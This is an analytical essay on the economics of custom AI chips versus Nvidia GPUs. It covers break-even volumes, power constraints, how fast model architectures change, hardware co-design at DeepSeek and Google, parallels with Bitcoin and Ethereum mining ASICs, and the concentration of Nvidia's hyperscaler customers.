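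Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, claims a larger saving. On the earnings call, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon divided Broadcom's forecast AI revenue by the gigawatts of computing its customers plan to install. The result was $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, whereas competitors had suggested about $40 billion. Tan replied that this proved the point, since a custom chip costs "less than half" as much as a GPU.

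The comparison makes Broadcom's chips look cheaper than they are. Tan had just said that customers planned 30 gigawatts over two years but would probably put somewhat less into production in that time. If the forecast revenue of $345 billion paid for only 20 gigawatts, it would come to $17 billion per gigawatt. Broadcom's sales may also leave out equipment that is included in the price of a GPU system. Patel and colleagues valued 400,000 Ironwood TPUs in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. They treat a million of these as slightly more than a gigawatt, so a gigawatt of racks costs a little under $25 billion. That is about 40 per cent less than the $40 billion for GPUs, whereas Rasgon's figures imply a saving of about 70 per cent.

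### When electricity is the limit

The break-even formula assumes that a company with slower chips can install more of them, but often it cannot, because a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity and a new one takes years to arrange. Patel and colleagues named power as Google's main bottleneck in late 2025. Google's contracts with new data-centre suppliers often took up to three years to sign. Tan told analysts that Broadcom's forecasts allow for the risk that customers will not have buildings and power ready for the chips it ships.

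Nvidia gives a figure of 2.5 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU, so a one-gigawatt site can power 400,000 of them. Suppose a custom chip uses the same power and does 80 per cent of the work. At the illustrative prices, filling the site with custom chips saves $22,000 per chip, or $8.8 billion in total, and $7.8 billion after design costs. But the company loses the work of 80,000 GPUs, and the site has no power left for more chips to make up the difference.

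How much that loss costs depends on what the work would have earned. Let v be the income from a GPU's work over its life, after all costs except those of the hardware and its operation. For two chips that use equal power, the break-even volume becomes

N = F / (p − c − (1 − r)v)

When v equals p + o, this formula is the same as the earlier one, because the company can replace the missing work by paying for more GPUs. When power is scarce, v can be much higher. The next table gives the least work that a custom chip must do to pay for itself when a gigawatt site holds 400,000 of them.

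| Income from a GPU's lifetime work (v) | Least work relative to a GPU |
|---|---|
| $60,000 (the cost of another GPU) | 67.5% |
| $100,000 | 80.5% |
| $300,000 | 93.5% |

The highest figure corresponds to Tan's claim that a frontier lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt, or $75,000 a year for each of 400,000 GPUs. Over four years, that is $300,000 per GPU. Broadcom had an interest in a high estimate, because Tan used it to explain why the company was helping Anthropic and OpenAI find finance. The estimate is also of revenue, from which a lab must pay researchers and other staff. But even if only a third of that revenue remained, the custom chip would have to do about 80 per cent of a GPU's work per watt.

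Huang's argument about cost is strongest on power use. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre wants it to generate as many tokens as possible, because the number of tokens determines the revenue. A cheap chip that wastes power produces fewer tokens from that gigawatt, which makes it a poor bargain.

By the same arithmetic, a custom chip that does 10 per cent more work per watt than a GPU would give the site the work of another 40,000 GPUs, worth $4 billion at $100,000 each, on top of the $7.8 billion saved on hardware. Huang said that Nvidia's systems generate the most tokens per watt in the world. Tan said that Jalapeño, the first custom accelerator that Broadcom developed with OpenAI, does more work per watt than Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra. Each was promoting his own company's products, and Tan compared Jalapeño with the generation before Rubin, on inference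 work for which OpenAI had designed the chip.

### GPUs improve while the custom chip is in design

Nvidia's yearly releases shrink a custom chip's advantage before the chip arrives. Suppose a company plans a chip 2.5 times as fast as today's best GPU and receives it two years later. If GPUs improve by 25 per cent a year, the best GPU will by then be 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times as fast as today's, and the custom chip will be only 1.6 times as fast as that. If GPUs improve by 60 per cent a year, the two will be about equally fast. If GPUs double in speed every year, the custom chip will be only 0.63 times as fast as the new GPU, just below the level at which it could ever pay for itself in the earlier example.

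The custom chip's advantage keeps shrinking after delivery. The last column of this table shows how long it makes sense to keep ordering a custom chip that is exactly as fast as the GPU on arrival. The calculation assumes the illustrative costs above, a constant GPU price and no further change to the custom chip.

| Annual improvement of GPUs | What remains of a 2.5-fold advantage after two years | How long an equal chip stays worth ordering |
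|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | about 2 years |
| 60% | about 1 | about 1 year |
| 100% | 0.63 | about 8 months |

A company has to reach the break-even volume within that period, because after it new GPUs do more work for the same money. Chips already installed can stay in use for longer, since they are already paid for. Fast improvement in GPUs therefore raises the annual demand a company needs to justify its own design. It also forces the company to develop a new generation almost every year and pay the fixed cost again each time.

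Delays matter for the same reason. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's Trillium TPU nearly matched the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 but arrived two years later. Ironwood, the next generation, nearly matched Blackwell and became generally available about one year after it. If GPUs improve by 60 per cent a year, shortening the delay from two years to one is worth as much as making the chip 60 per cent faster. Schedules are also hard to predict. Tan said Broadcom was shipping the TPU 8i before its competitor MediaTek had delivered the 8t, even though Google had started the 8t first.

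Thompson and Spanuth studied an earlier version of this choice, between specialised chips and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They counted GPUs as specialised chips. They calculated how many specialised chips a buyer would need before the faster chip repaid its higher cost, given that CPUs would continue to improve.

| Annual improvement of CPUs | Chips needed if the specialised chip is 100 times as fast | Chips needed if it is twice as fast |
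|---|---|---|
| 48% (the early 2000s) | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8% (2008–2013) | 15,000 | 81,000 |

When CPUs improved by nearly half each year, a specialised chip that was a hundred times faster still needed a large market to be worth designing. Once improvement slowed to 8 per cent a year, a chip that was twice as fast was worth designing at about the same volume. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip can use the latest manufacturing technology, so the difference between them comes from the design cost. That cost makes each specialised chip more expensive, so its owner must use it for longer and gives up more CPU upgrades in the meantime.

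The thresholds do not apply to AI chips. They correspond to a design cost of about $30 million and a manufacturing cost of $50 per chip. Spread over 81,000 chips, the design adds $370 to each, for a total of $420, compared with about $100 for a CPU. For the same money, the buyer could have bought 4.2 CPUs, one after another, and used each for four years, so in this calculation the specialised chip has to stay in use for nearly 17 years. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four or five years.

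The mechanism still applies, with GPUs now in the position that CPUs once held. Thompson and Spanuth also describe a feedback loop that can extend or end a chip's lead. Sales of a general-purpose chip pay for improvements, which attract more buyers. If some buyers switch to specialised chips, sales pay for less improvement, which gives more of the remaining buyers a reason to switch. Nvidia's sales are still growing fast enough to pay for improvements that attract more buyers.

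Huang gave Dwarkesh Patel very different figures for how fast GPUs improve. He put the gain from better manufacturing, which TPUs share, at about 25 per cent a year, but said that Blackwell had turned out to be 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper. He also promised that the cost of a token on Nvidia's systems would fall tenfold every year. Nvidia gets the larger gains by changing chips, networks, software and algorithms together.

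The calculation should count only improvements that the custom chip cannot share. If a new way of dividing a model among many chips makes both GPUs and TPUs three times as fast, their relative performance does not change. Many algorithmic gains help both chips in this way, though some need circuits or connections that only one of them has. A tenfold annual gain confined to GPUs would have made every custom chip obsolete within months, and Google and Anthropic would hardly have kept ordering TPUs by the gigawatt. The rate of GPU-only improvement must therefore be far lower, but the available figures do not show whether it is closer to 25 or 100 per cent a year.

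### What the chips have cost in practice

When Amazon introduced its Trainium2 servers in December 2024, it claimed that their "price performance" was 30 to 40 per cent better than that of its GPU servers. At that rate, the same work would cost customers 23 to 29 per cent less. But Amazon sets the rental price of both kinds of server, so it could increase the saving by accepting less profit on Trainium or charging more for GPUs. The saving therefore doesn't show whether Amazon has recovered the cost of designing the chip.

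Dylan Patel's estimates of rental prices per gigawatt allow a rough check of Amazon's claim that Trainium gives customers 30 to 40 per cent more work per dollar. He puts Trainium at $10 billion a year and GPUs, before the shortages, at $12.5 billion, so Trainium costs 20 per cent less for the same power. If both did equal work per watt, Trainium would give 25 per cent more work per dollar. To give 30 to 40 per cent more, it would have to do 4 to 12 per cent more work per watt. These rents may not describe the same generations of chips as Amazon's claim, but they make a considerable saving plausible.

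Patel and colleagues estimated the total cost of ownership for TPUs, including purchase, power and upkeep. Each Ironwood TPU cost Google about 44 per cent less than Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200. Ironwood's peak speed and memory bandwidth were about 10 per cent lower, so Google paid about 38 per cent less per unit of peak performance. Customers who rent TPUs also pay Google's profit. Their estimated cost was up to 30 per cent below that of a GB200 and 41 per cent below that of a GB300, which has more memory. Compared with a GB200, these customers save about 22 per cent per unit of peak performance.

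Renting a chip costs much more than buying it because the rent also covers the building, power, financing and Google's profit. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic would buy 400,000 of its million TPUs for $25,000 each and rent the other 600,000 from Google for about $42 billion, or $70,000 each. In the break-even formula, most of that difference falls under the other costs, o, which a cheaper chip doesn't reduce.

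Chips also differ in how much of their peak performance they reach. Patel and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training on Nvidia's GPUs reaches 30 per cent of the peak. Even in tests designed to get the most out of each chip, Hopper reached about 80 per cent, Blackwell somewhere in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 series between 50 and 70. Patel and colleagues believe that TPUs reach a larger share of their peak, partly because Google used them mainly itself and so had little reason to inflate the advertised peak. Google also gives up some speed to make TPUs more reliable, so that fewer stand idle for repairs.

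A renter can lose the saving if its engineers can't use the cheaper chip well. If a customer reaches 30 per cent of a GB200's peak, Ironwood at a 30 per cent lower rent is cheaper for the same work only if the customer gets more than about 23 per cent of its peak. Anthropic has engineers who previously worked on Google's compilers and can write fast kernels for TPUs. A less experienced team might reach only 20 per cent on Ironwood and pay more than it would for the same work on the GB200. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often make a lab's software twice as fast, and this help comes with the high price of the hardware. A company with its own chip has to employ people to do that work.

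Huang rejected the claims of lower costs. He told Dwarkesh Patel that no platform offers more performance for its total cost than Nvidia's, and challenged Amazon to publicly demonstrate its claimed 40 per cent advantage. He complained that neither the TPU nor Trainium would appear on InferenceMAX, a benchmark from SemiAnalysis. He also invited Amazon to enter Trainium in MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons.

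InferenceMAX, which SemiAnalysis has since renamed InferenceX, measures how many tokens a system produces at different speeds of service and combines the results with estimates of the system's cost. That is close to what Amazon and Nvidia disagree about. MLPerf times systems on standard training and inference tasks without recording their price, so an entry from Amazon could show how fast Trainium is but not which chip is cheaper. Google has entered several generations of TPU in MLPerf, including Trillium.

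A company's decision not to enter a chip in a benchmark is weak evidence that the chip would lose. Nvidia sells to thousands of customers who compare published results, whereas Google and Amazon can let a few very large customers test chips privately. Anthropic's orders are evidence that those tests went well, but Huang disputes this too. He says Anthropic chose TPUs and Trainium because Google and Amazon invested billions in it when Nvidia was not ready to do so. Such an investment works like a discount on the chips, so the orders are a less reliable guide to their cost.

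Seven months after Huang's challenge, SemiAnalysis published the comparison in which Trainium3 and TPUs matched or beat the GB300 on cost per token. This is strong evidence that custom chips sometimes offer more for the money. But Nvidia was already replacing the GB300 with Rubin, and it plans to replace Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027, when Amazon's Trainium4 is due.

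## How changes in AI models make specialised chips obsolete

The break-even calculations assumed that a custom chip does the same share of a GPU's work throughout its life. But that share depends on the models the chip runs, and researchers may change those several times before the chip is retired. An accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which assumes in its carbon calculations that a TPU then runs for six years. A team that starts designing a chip in 2026 therefore has to predict what models will need from about 2028 to 2034.

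### The odds of staying on target

Suppose that changes large enough to upset a chip's design arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that none has arrived after t years is e^(−λt). If the chip starts work L years after its designers fix the specification and then runs for T years, the average of that chance over its working life is

q = e^(−λL)(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

This is the expected share of its service life in which the chip still runs the kind of model its designers had in mind.

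If the lag is two years, the service life is five years, and a disruptive change comes once every five years on average, then λ is 0.2. The chance that the change comes before the first chip starts work is 33 per cent. The chance that it still hasn't come when the chip retires is only 25 per cent. Averaged over the five years of service, the chance that it hasn't come, q, is 42 per cent.

The severity of a change in AI models, s, is the share of its performance that a chip loses. The chip's expected performance over its life is 1 − s(1 − q). A programmable chip might lose a fifth of its speed on the new models (s = 0.2), while a fixed-function chip might not run them at all (s = 1).

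| Disruptive changes a year (λ) | Expected time on target (q) | Performance kept by a programmable chip (s = 0.2) | Performance kept by a fixed-function chip (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 88% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 83% | 14% |

Many chips fall somewhere between these two cases, because an ordinary processor can take over the steps that their circuits don't support.

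Even a small loss of performance when models change can make a custom chip's design cost much harder to recover. In the earlier example, a chip that did 80 per cent of a GPU's work broke even at a volume of 100,000. If λ is 0.2 and s is 0.2, the same chip averages 71 per cent of a GPU's work over its life, and the break-even volume rises to about 224,000. If s is above 0.36, the chip never pays for itself. These figures assume that the GPU loses nothing when models change, which biases the comparison in the GPU's favour.

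The formula also assumes that the company always installs its chips. But if models change during the design period, the company can cancel the order and lose only the design cost. If they don't change, the chip starts work on target, and its expected time on target is 63 per cent rather than 42. GPU buyers get the same advantage without paying for a design. Nvidia also fixes its designs years ahead, but its customers can see how a GPU runs current models before they order it.

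Companies can improve their odds by designing faster or replacing chips sooner. At λ = 0.2, cutting the lag from two years to one raises q to 52 per cent, and cutting the service life from five years to three raises it to 50 per cent. MBI Deep Dives' *The ASIC-GPU Standoff* quotes OpenAI as saying it took nine months to get its Jalapeño chip from initial design to the final files for the factory. Manufacturing and installation add to that time.

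### How often the target has moved

Jensen Huang has argued that AI needs programmable chips because researchers keep inventing new kinds of model. His examples, given to Dwarkesh Patel, were new attention mechanisms, hybrids with state-space models (which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word), and models that combine word-by-word generation with diffusion (which refines a rough version of the whole answer in steps). Huang sells programmable chips, but Dylan Patel, who does not, reported much the same uncertainty inside the labs. He told Sequoia he worries that a specialised design may reach a "local minimum", meaning a chip that is the best possible for models close to today's but wrong for whatever replaces them.

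Google's TPUs have already been through such a change. Work on TPU v2, the first TPU for training, was well under way by May 2016, and Google installed the chip in 2017. The transformer paper came out that December, too late to influence the design. Fifteen months later, transformers made up 21 per cent of the work on Google's TPUs. Their share reached 60 per cent by 2022 and 74 per cent in 2026. Recurrent networks, an older design for text and speech, almost disappeared.

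Yet Jouppi and colleagues show that every training TPU up to Ironwood, released in 2025, has the same block diagram as TPU v2. Each has two large cores with systolic arrays for multiplying matrices, vector units for other arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory and direct links to its neighbours. Google mostly made these parts larger, faster or more numerous. A full TPU system grew from 256 chips to 9,216, and its peak speed rose about 3,600-fold. The design lasted because transformers, like the networks they replaced, spend most of their time multiplying large matrices.

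SparseCores, one of the more specialised parts of Google's TPUs, remained useful after AI models changed. Google designed them to look up entries in tables for models that recommend advertising and video. As transformers took over, engineers used them to combine results from many chips and to pick out the highest values in a list, which some new forms of attention require. This was possible because each SparseCore contains a small programmable processor. Including them was also a small risk, since they take up only about 5 per cent of the chip's area and power. However, the TPU 8i has no SparseCores.

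Diffusion models, which form part of one of Huang's examples, already run on TPUs and account for more of Google's work than the convolutional networks that once dominated image recognition. This weakens the claim that such models need a GPU. The main components of a hybrid model suit TPUs, though some of its other steps might not.

The TPU's record is less reassuring about individual chips. Google introduced training TPUs in 2017, 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2025, so it could adjust the design each time. But a company that had bought only TPU v2 would now own chips with a hundredth of Ironwood's peak speed. Patel told Sequoia that Google tunes each generation of its Gemini models to a particular TPU, and that these models run much worse on older hardware. He also said that some Google projects outside Gemini mainly use GPUs, and suggested that AI for science may need different algorithms from language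 models.

Ten years is also a short record. If changes that upset the basic TPU design arrived at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be under 1 per cent. At 0.2 a year, the chance would be 14 per cent, which is low but not negligible, and a new chip's expected time on target would be only 42 per cent. Jouppi and colleagues, all of whom work at Google, concede that not every accelerator has had such a stable design. Because the TPU is a chip that succeeded, a fair estimate of λ would also have to include chips that failed.

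The details of models have changed much faster than their basic operation. The Chinese lab DeepSeek publishes its designs, so outsiders can follow what happened to its attention mechanism:

- In 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model compressed the cache that it keeps for each user's text. V3 kept this method.
- In 2025, V3.2 added sparse attention, in which each new token looks back at only a selection of earlier ones.
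- In 2026, V4 combined two methods, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains. One merges small groups of tokens into single entries and then selects among them. The other merges much larger groups and looks at all of them.
- In September 2026, V4.1-Flash dropped the second method and let different layers of the model share one cache.

These changes greatly reduced the memory the model needs for its cache. V3's cache took 70 kilobytes per token. In V4.1-Flash, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), so a million tokens need about 0.9 gigabytes instead of 70. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger version of V4 already needed only 27 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic per token at a million tokens. V4.1-Flash also nearly halves the arithmetic for reading a prompt, because most of the prompt passes through only half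 of the model's layers.

A designer who expected caches to keep growing would have put too much memory on a chip for this model, though the chip's owner could use the spare memory to serve more people. A chip made only for reading prompts would have less work, unless prompts grew enough to compensate. A start-up whose chips have fast but small memories would benefit. The formula counts every change as a loss, but some changes turn a chip that was a poor choice the year before into a good one.

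Rough values of λ for different kinds of assumption show why a TPU can last while narrower designs cannot. The table uses the same two-year lag and five-year life. The rates are guesses based on this short history.

| What the circuits depend on | How often it has changed | λ | Expected time on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | Not in the TPU's ten years | 0.05 | 80% |
| The leading family of models | Once in about ten years | 0.1 | 64% |
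| One lab's form of attention | More than once a year at DeepSeek | 1 | 3% |

DeepSeek could change its models' attention mechanism so often because it only had to write new kernels for chips it already had. It used the programming language TileLang to try variants quickly. If the details of attention had been fixed in the chips' circuits, each variant would have required a new chip.

### Models that fit the chips

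Labs also design their models to suit the chips they have, a practice known as co-design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek did this with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with links slowed to comply with export rules. Each GPU could exchange data with the seven others in its server at about 160 gigabytes a second, but with GPUs in other servers at only about 40.

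That difference shaped the design of V3, which has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that every token uses. With the experts spread over eight servers, a token might have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek's software sends one copy of the token to each server that needs it and passes it on over the fast internal links, so traffic on the slow network depends on how many servers each token goes to. DeepSeek then placed 32 experts on each server and designed the model so that each token uses experts on at most four servers, which halves the worst-case traffic on the slow network.

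Newer hardware largely removes the reason for the rule. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication would limit a model like V3 to 67 tokens a second per user on the slow network, but to about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, where fast links join 72 GPUs. These are theoretical limits, not measured speeds, but the gap shows how a compromise that made sense for one generation of chips can needlessly restrict a model on the next.

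Co-design also leads labs to abandon ideas that existing chips handle poorly. DeepSeek tried an 8-bit number format based on logarithms, and in its tests training was more accurate with it than with the standard 8-bit formats. But GPUs were slow at converting numbers into and out of the format, which could add 50 to 100 per cent to the communication work, so DeepSeek did not use it.

Hooker (2020) calls this kind of outcome the "hardware lottery", which an idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices to train networks with many layers. GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics, happened to solve that problem. In 2012 a Google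 team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Some specialised machines of the 1980s also became obsolete when AI changed. Hooker describes how the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth-generation computer project favoured programs that reasoned with logical rules, then the leading approach to AI, and were poorly suited to the neural networks that later replaced those programs. They were caught in the kind of local minimum Patel worries about, though in their case the whole approach to AI changed, not just the kind of attention.

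A change that large would hurt GPUs too. Hooker cites a 2019 study by Paul Barham and Michael Isard of capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. These networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because their operations did not break down into large matrix multiplications. A model that made little use of matrix units would waste much of a modern GPU.

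The hardware lottery makes such a change less likely. Researchers test ideas on the chips they have, drop the ideas that run slowly and publish those that run well. *Beyond Moore's Law* raises the possibility that researchers neglect text diffusion because the hardware favours transformers. The rate λ therefore depends partly on which chips are already in use. The millions of matrix units in data centres help keep matrix multiplication central to AI, which protects TPUs as well as GPUs.

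The protection depends on whose chips a model's designers use. Google can design Gemini to suit a TPU before the chip leaves the factory. Patel says that OpenAI's models use a smaller fraction of their weights for each token than Anthropic's do, and that this makes TPUs a potentially terrible choice for OpenAI and GPUs a potentially terrible choice for training Anthropic's models. Most open models come from labs that use GPUs, so a company that wants to run them has a reason to buy GPUs even if it doesn't rely on Nvidia's software. A start-up with a new chip but no AI lab of its own has to run models designed for other hardware.

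DeepSeek has begun to adapt its models to chips from more than one maker. Its engineers tested V4's method of moving tokens between experts on Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. On both, it made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong existing methods. Chow and Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that Huawei had adapted its newest chips to V4 on the day of the model's release. Huang had warned Dwarkesh Patel that if Nvidia could not sell in China, Chinese labs would optimise their open models for Chinese chips, and those models would spread the use of those chips to other countries. He was arguing for permission to sell in China, but Nvidia has benefited from the same mechanism.

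Co-design can also make a chip more vulnerable to changes in AI models. *DeepSeek-V4* recommends that hardware makers balance bandwidth against arithmetic, because bandwidth beyond what the model needs would add cost but little speed. V4-Pro, the larger version of the model, performs 6,144 arithmetic operations for each byte it sends between experts. A chip with one gigabyte a second of link bandwidth for every 6.1 teraFLOPS of arithmetic can therefore send this data without delaying computation.

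But the figure of 6,144 is twice the inner width of V4-Pro's experts, so a later model with experts half as wide would do only 3,072 operations for each byte communicated. On a chip with exactly the recommended balance, communication would then take twice as long as arithmetic. The multipliers would be idle half the time, so s would be 0.5 for that part of the model. A maker that paid for spare bandwidth would have a chip that was slightly worse for V4-Pro but much better for the later model.

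### How narrow a chip can afford to be

In *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, Lu (2026) treats the problem as dividing up a fixed amount of hardware. Amdahl's law, from 1967, describes how the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors. Lu instead splits the work by whether more computing keeps improving the result. It does for a share S of the work, as when a language model reasons for longer. The remaining share, 1 − S, has a natural limit. In graphics, for instance, once a picture's resolution is set, more computing adds little to the step that works out which objects are visible.

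Specialised circuits do the limited work R times as efficiently as programmable ones, but in Lu's model they cannot help with the rest, because its methods keep changing. If the designer gives a share x of the hardware to specialised circuits, the total time is

T = (1 − S)/(1 + (R − 1)x) + S/(1 − x)

Moving a very small share of the hardware to specialised circuits speeds up the limited work in proportion to (1 − S)(R − 1) and slows down the rest in proportion to S. The move is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the loss, so R must be greater than 1/(1 − S).

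| Share of work that keeps benefiting from more computing (S) | Best share for circuits that are ten times as efficient | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.9 | none | none |

At S = 0.95, specialised circuits would have to be more than 20 times as efficient to be worth any space on the chip. Lu expects S to keep rising in AI as labs find new ways to turn computing into better answers, and concludes that designers should leave most of a chip programmable.

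This is an argument against chips built for a single model or form of attention. It has little bearing on the choice between GPUs and TPUs, because Lu classes the TPU with programmable chips. Google specialised the TPU for matrix arithmetic as a whole, which makes up a growing share of the work.

The threshold also assumes that specialised circuits sit idle while the programmable ones do the rest of the work. That is realistic for one chip running one task, but a cloud company can put the two kinds of circuit in separate machines and keep both busy with different customers' requests. Suppose S is 0.9 and a specialised machine is only twice as efficient on the remaining tenth of the work. The company then needs 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95 of the hardware it would need with programmable machines alone. It saves 5 per cent with a twofold advantage, whereas Lu's formula would require a tenfold one. On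 a large enough fleet, that saving can repay the cost of designing the chip. A company with one rack couldn't keep the specialised machine busy, so Lu's threshold would still apply.

### Bitcoin and Ethereum mining

Bitcoin mining is an example of a workload that never changes. Miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when combined with a list of transactions and run twice through a function called SHA-256. There is no shortcut, so they try one number after another, and the miner who gets the most attempts from each unit of electricity has the lowest costs.

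Bitcoin miners started with ordinary processors in 2009, began moving to GPUs in 2010 and got the first ASIC machines in 2013. A good graphics card made about 400 million attempts a second on roughly 200 watts, while an early ASIC machine made more than 60 billion on about 600 watts, or some 50 times as many for the same electricity. GPUs soon earned too little Bitcoin to pay for their power. Bitcoin's users have never replaced SHA-256, so λ has been zero, and Bitcoin ASICs become obsolete only when better ones appear.

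This precedent supports the view that custom chips will win once AI stops changing, but AI chips have much less to gain from specialisation. SHA-256 applies simple operations to a few dozen bytes and needs almost no memory, so an ASIC can omit nearly everything else on a GPU. An AI accelerator still needs expensive memory and fast links, and GPUs already contain matrix units. The savings that Amazon claims for Trainium, and that SemiAnalysis estimates for TPUs, are mostly between 20 and 45 per cent, far short of a factor of 50.

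By contrast, the developers of Ethereum, which started in 2015, wanted people to be able to mine with ordinary graphics cards, so they chose a function that reads scattered pieces of a dataset larger than a gigabyte. Memory bandwidth limited mining speed, and GPUs already had plenty of it. The Ethereum ASIC that the Chinese company Bitmain released in 2018 did about as much work per watt as a good graphics card. The dataset also grew every few days, and within a few years it no longer fitted in the ASIC's memory.

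Ethereum's developers had also said from the beginning that they planned to abolish mining, so even an efficient specialised machine was a risky purchase. Mining ended in September 2022. GPU owners could sell their cards to gamers or use them for other computing, but owners of Ethereum ASICs could only switch to a few smaller currencies that used similar hash functions, none of which could absorb so much capacity. CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, began as an Ethereum miner and started renting out GPUs before mining ended.

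## What it means that a few companies buy most of the chips

Nvidia gets more than half its data-centre revenue from companies large enough to design their own chips. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue and other customers paid $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's official filing.

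### Who buys from Nvidia

In these accounts, hyperscalers are the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The other group contains neoclouds, industrial companies, other businesses and national projects. The table shows the split between the two groups since 2024.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers, $ billion | All others, $ billion | Hyperscalers' share | Share before Nvidia reclassified one customer |
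|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 48% | 47% |
| April 2025 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 57% | 45% |
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 59% | 58% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 69% | 59% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 68% | 54% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% | 50% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% | – |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% | – |

The last column uses the figures NVIDIA first published for the April 2026 quarter, in which revenue seemed to split almost evenly between hyperscale companies and all other customers. A quarter later, NVIDIA moved one customer into the hyperscale group because its business model had changed, and restated the earlier quarters. NVIDIA did not name the customer, but the difference between the original and restated figures shows how much that customer spent. Its spending rose from $0.3 billion to $8.4 billion in two quarters. The larger figure, for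 the quarter to January 2026, was 12 per cent of NVIDIA's total revenue and nearly 30 per cent of the revenue first reported for the non-hyperscale group, which was supposed to show how varied NVIDIA's market was.

On the restated figures, the hyperscalers' share peaked in October 2025 and then fell for three quarters. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected other customers to provide most of the growth in the October quarter, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Instead, sales to hyperscalers grew by $11.4 billion and sales to the others by $7.2 billion. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) connects this with Nvidia's stricter terms for helping neoclouds with finance. But the hyperscalers' share rose by only about one percentage point, which the timing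 of a few deliveries could easily explain.

Kress told analysts on the August call that customers other than hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data-centre business. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*, took this to mean that Nvidia does not depend only on the budgets of four or five technology companies. But some of that half is also hyperscaler demand, because Kress said hyperscalers were renting capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own. She did not say how much, but if a fifth of the other group's purchases in October served hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' real share would be 65 per cent rather than 56.

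Ordinary companies with GPUs on their own premises are a small part of the market. According to Kress, car companies spent $8 billion on such systems in the year to July 2026, and finance, manufacturing and health care together spent $7 billion. The total of $15 billion is about 5 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year.

The hyperscalers' budgets are far larger than their purchases from Nvidia. Kress expected the five largest to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. In the four quarters to October 2026, Nvidia sold about $194 billion of equipment to its hyperscale customer group, roughly a quarter of the 2026 figure. Much of the rest pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, some of it for sites that will open years later, but some also pays for custom chips. A $1 billion chip design would cost one of the five about 0.6 per cent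 of an average annual budget of $160 billion.

### Counting buyers by their size

A simple count of Nvidia's customers would run to thousands and reveal little, because most of them buy so few chips. Economists often use an effective number of buyers, which gives more weight to the large ones. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the buyers' shares of all purchases, the effective number is

1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

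If ten companies each buy 10 per cent of the chips, the effective number of buyers is 1/(10 × 0.01) = 10. If one company buys half of the chips and fifty others buy 1 per cent each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255. Although there are 51 buyers, the effective number is 3.9, so the market is about as concentrated as one with four equal buyers.

Nvidia's filings show that three direct customers provided 21, 17 and 16 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026. A year earlier, the two largest provided 16 and 14 per cent. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides a tenth or more of its revenue, so every other customer must have provided less than that. The effective number of customers in the 2026 quarter was therefore between 7, if the remaining 46 per cent of revenue came from a few customers just below the threshold,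 and 10, if it came from very many tiny ones. The same method gives a range of 9 to 22 for a year earlier, so direct sales had probably become more concentrated.

The largest direct customers' shares of NVIDIA's revenue vary a good deal with the period. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* for the fiscal year to January 2026 lists one direct customer at 22 per cent. For the six months to July 2026, the largest three provided 16, 15 and 13 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Those shares put the effective number of customers between 8 and 15.

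Nvidia's direct customers often buy chips that other companies will own. They include distributors and the manufacturers that build servers for clouds, as well as some clouds and AI labs. A manufacturer may buy for several hyperscalers, each of which may also order through other manufacturers. A server maker that accounts for a fifth of Nvidia's sales has little power over Nvidia if its own customers have already decided which chip they want.

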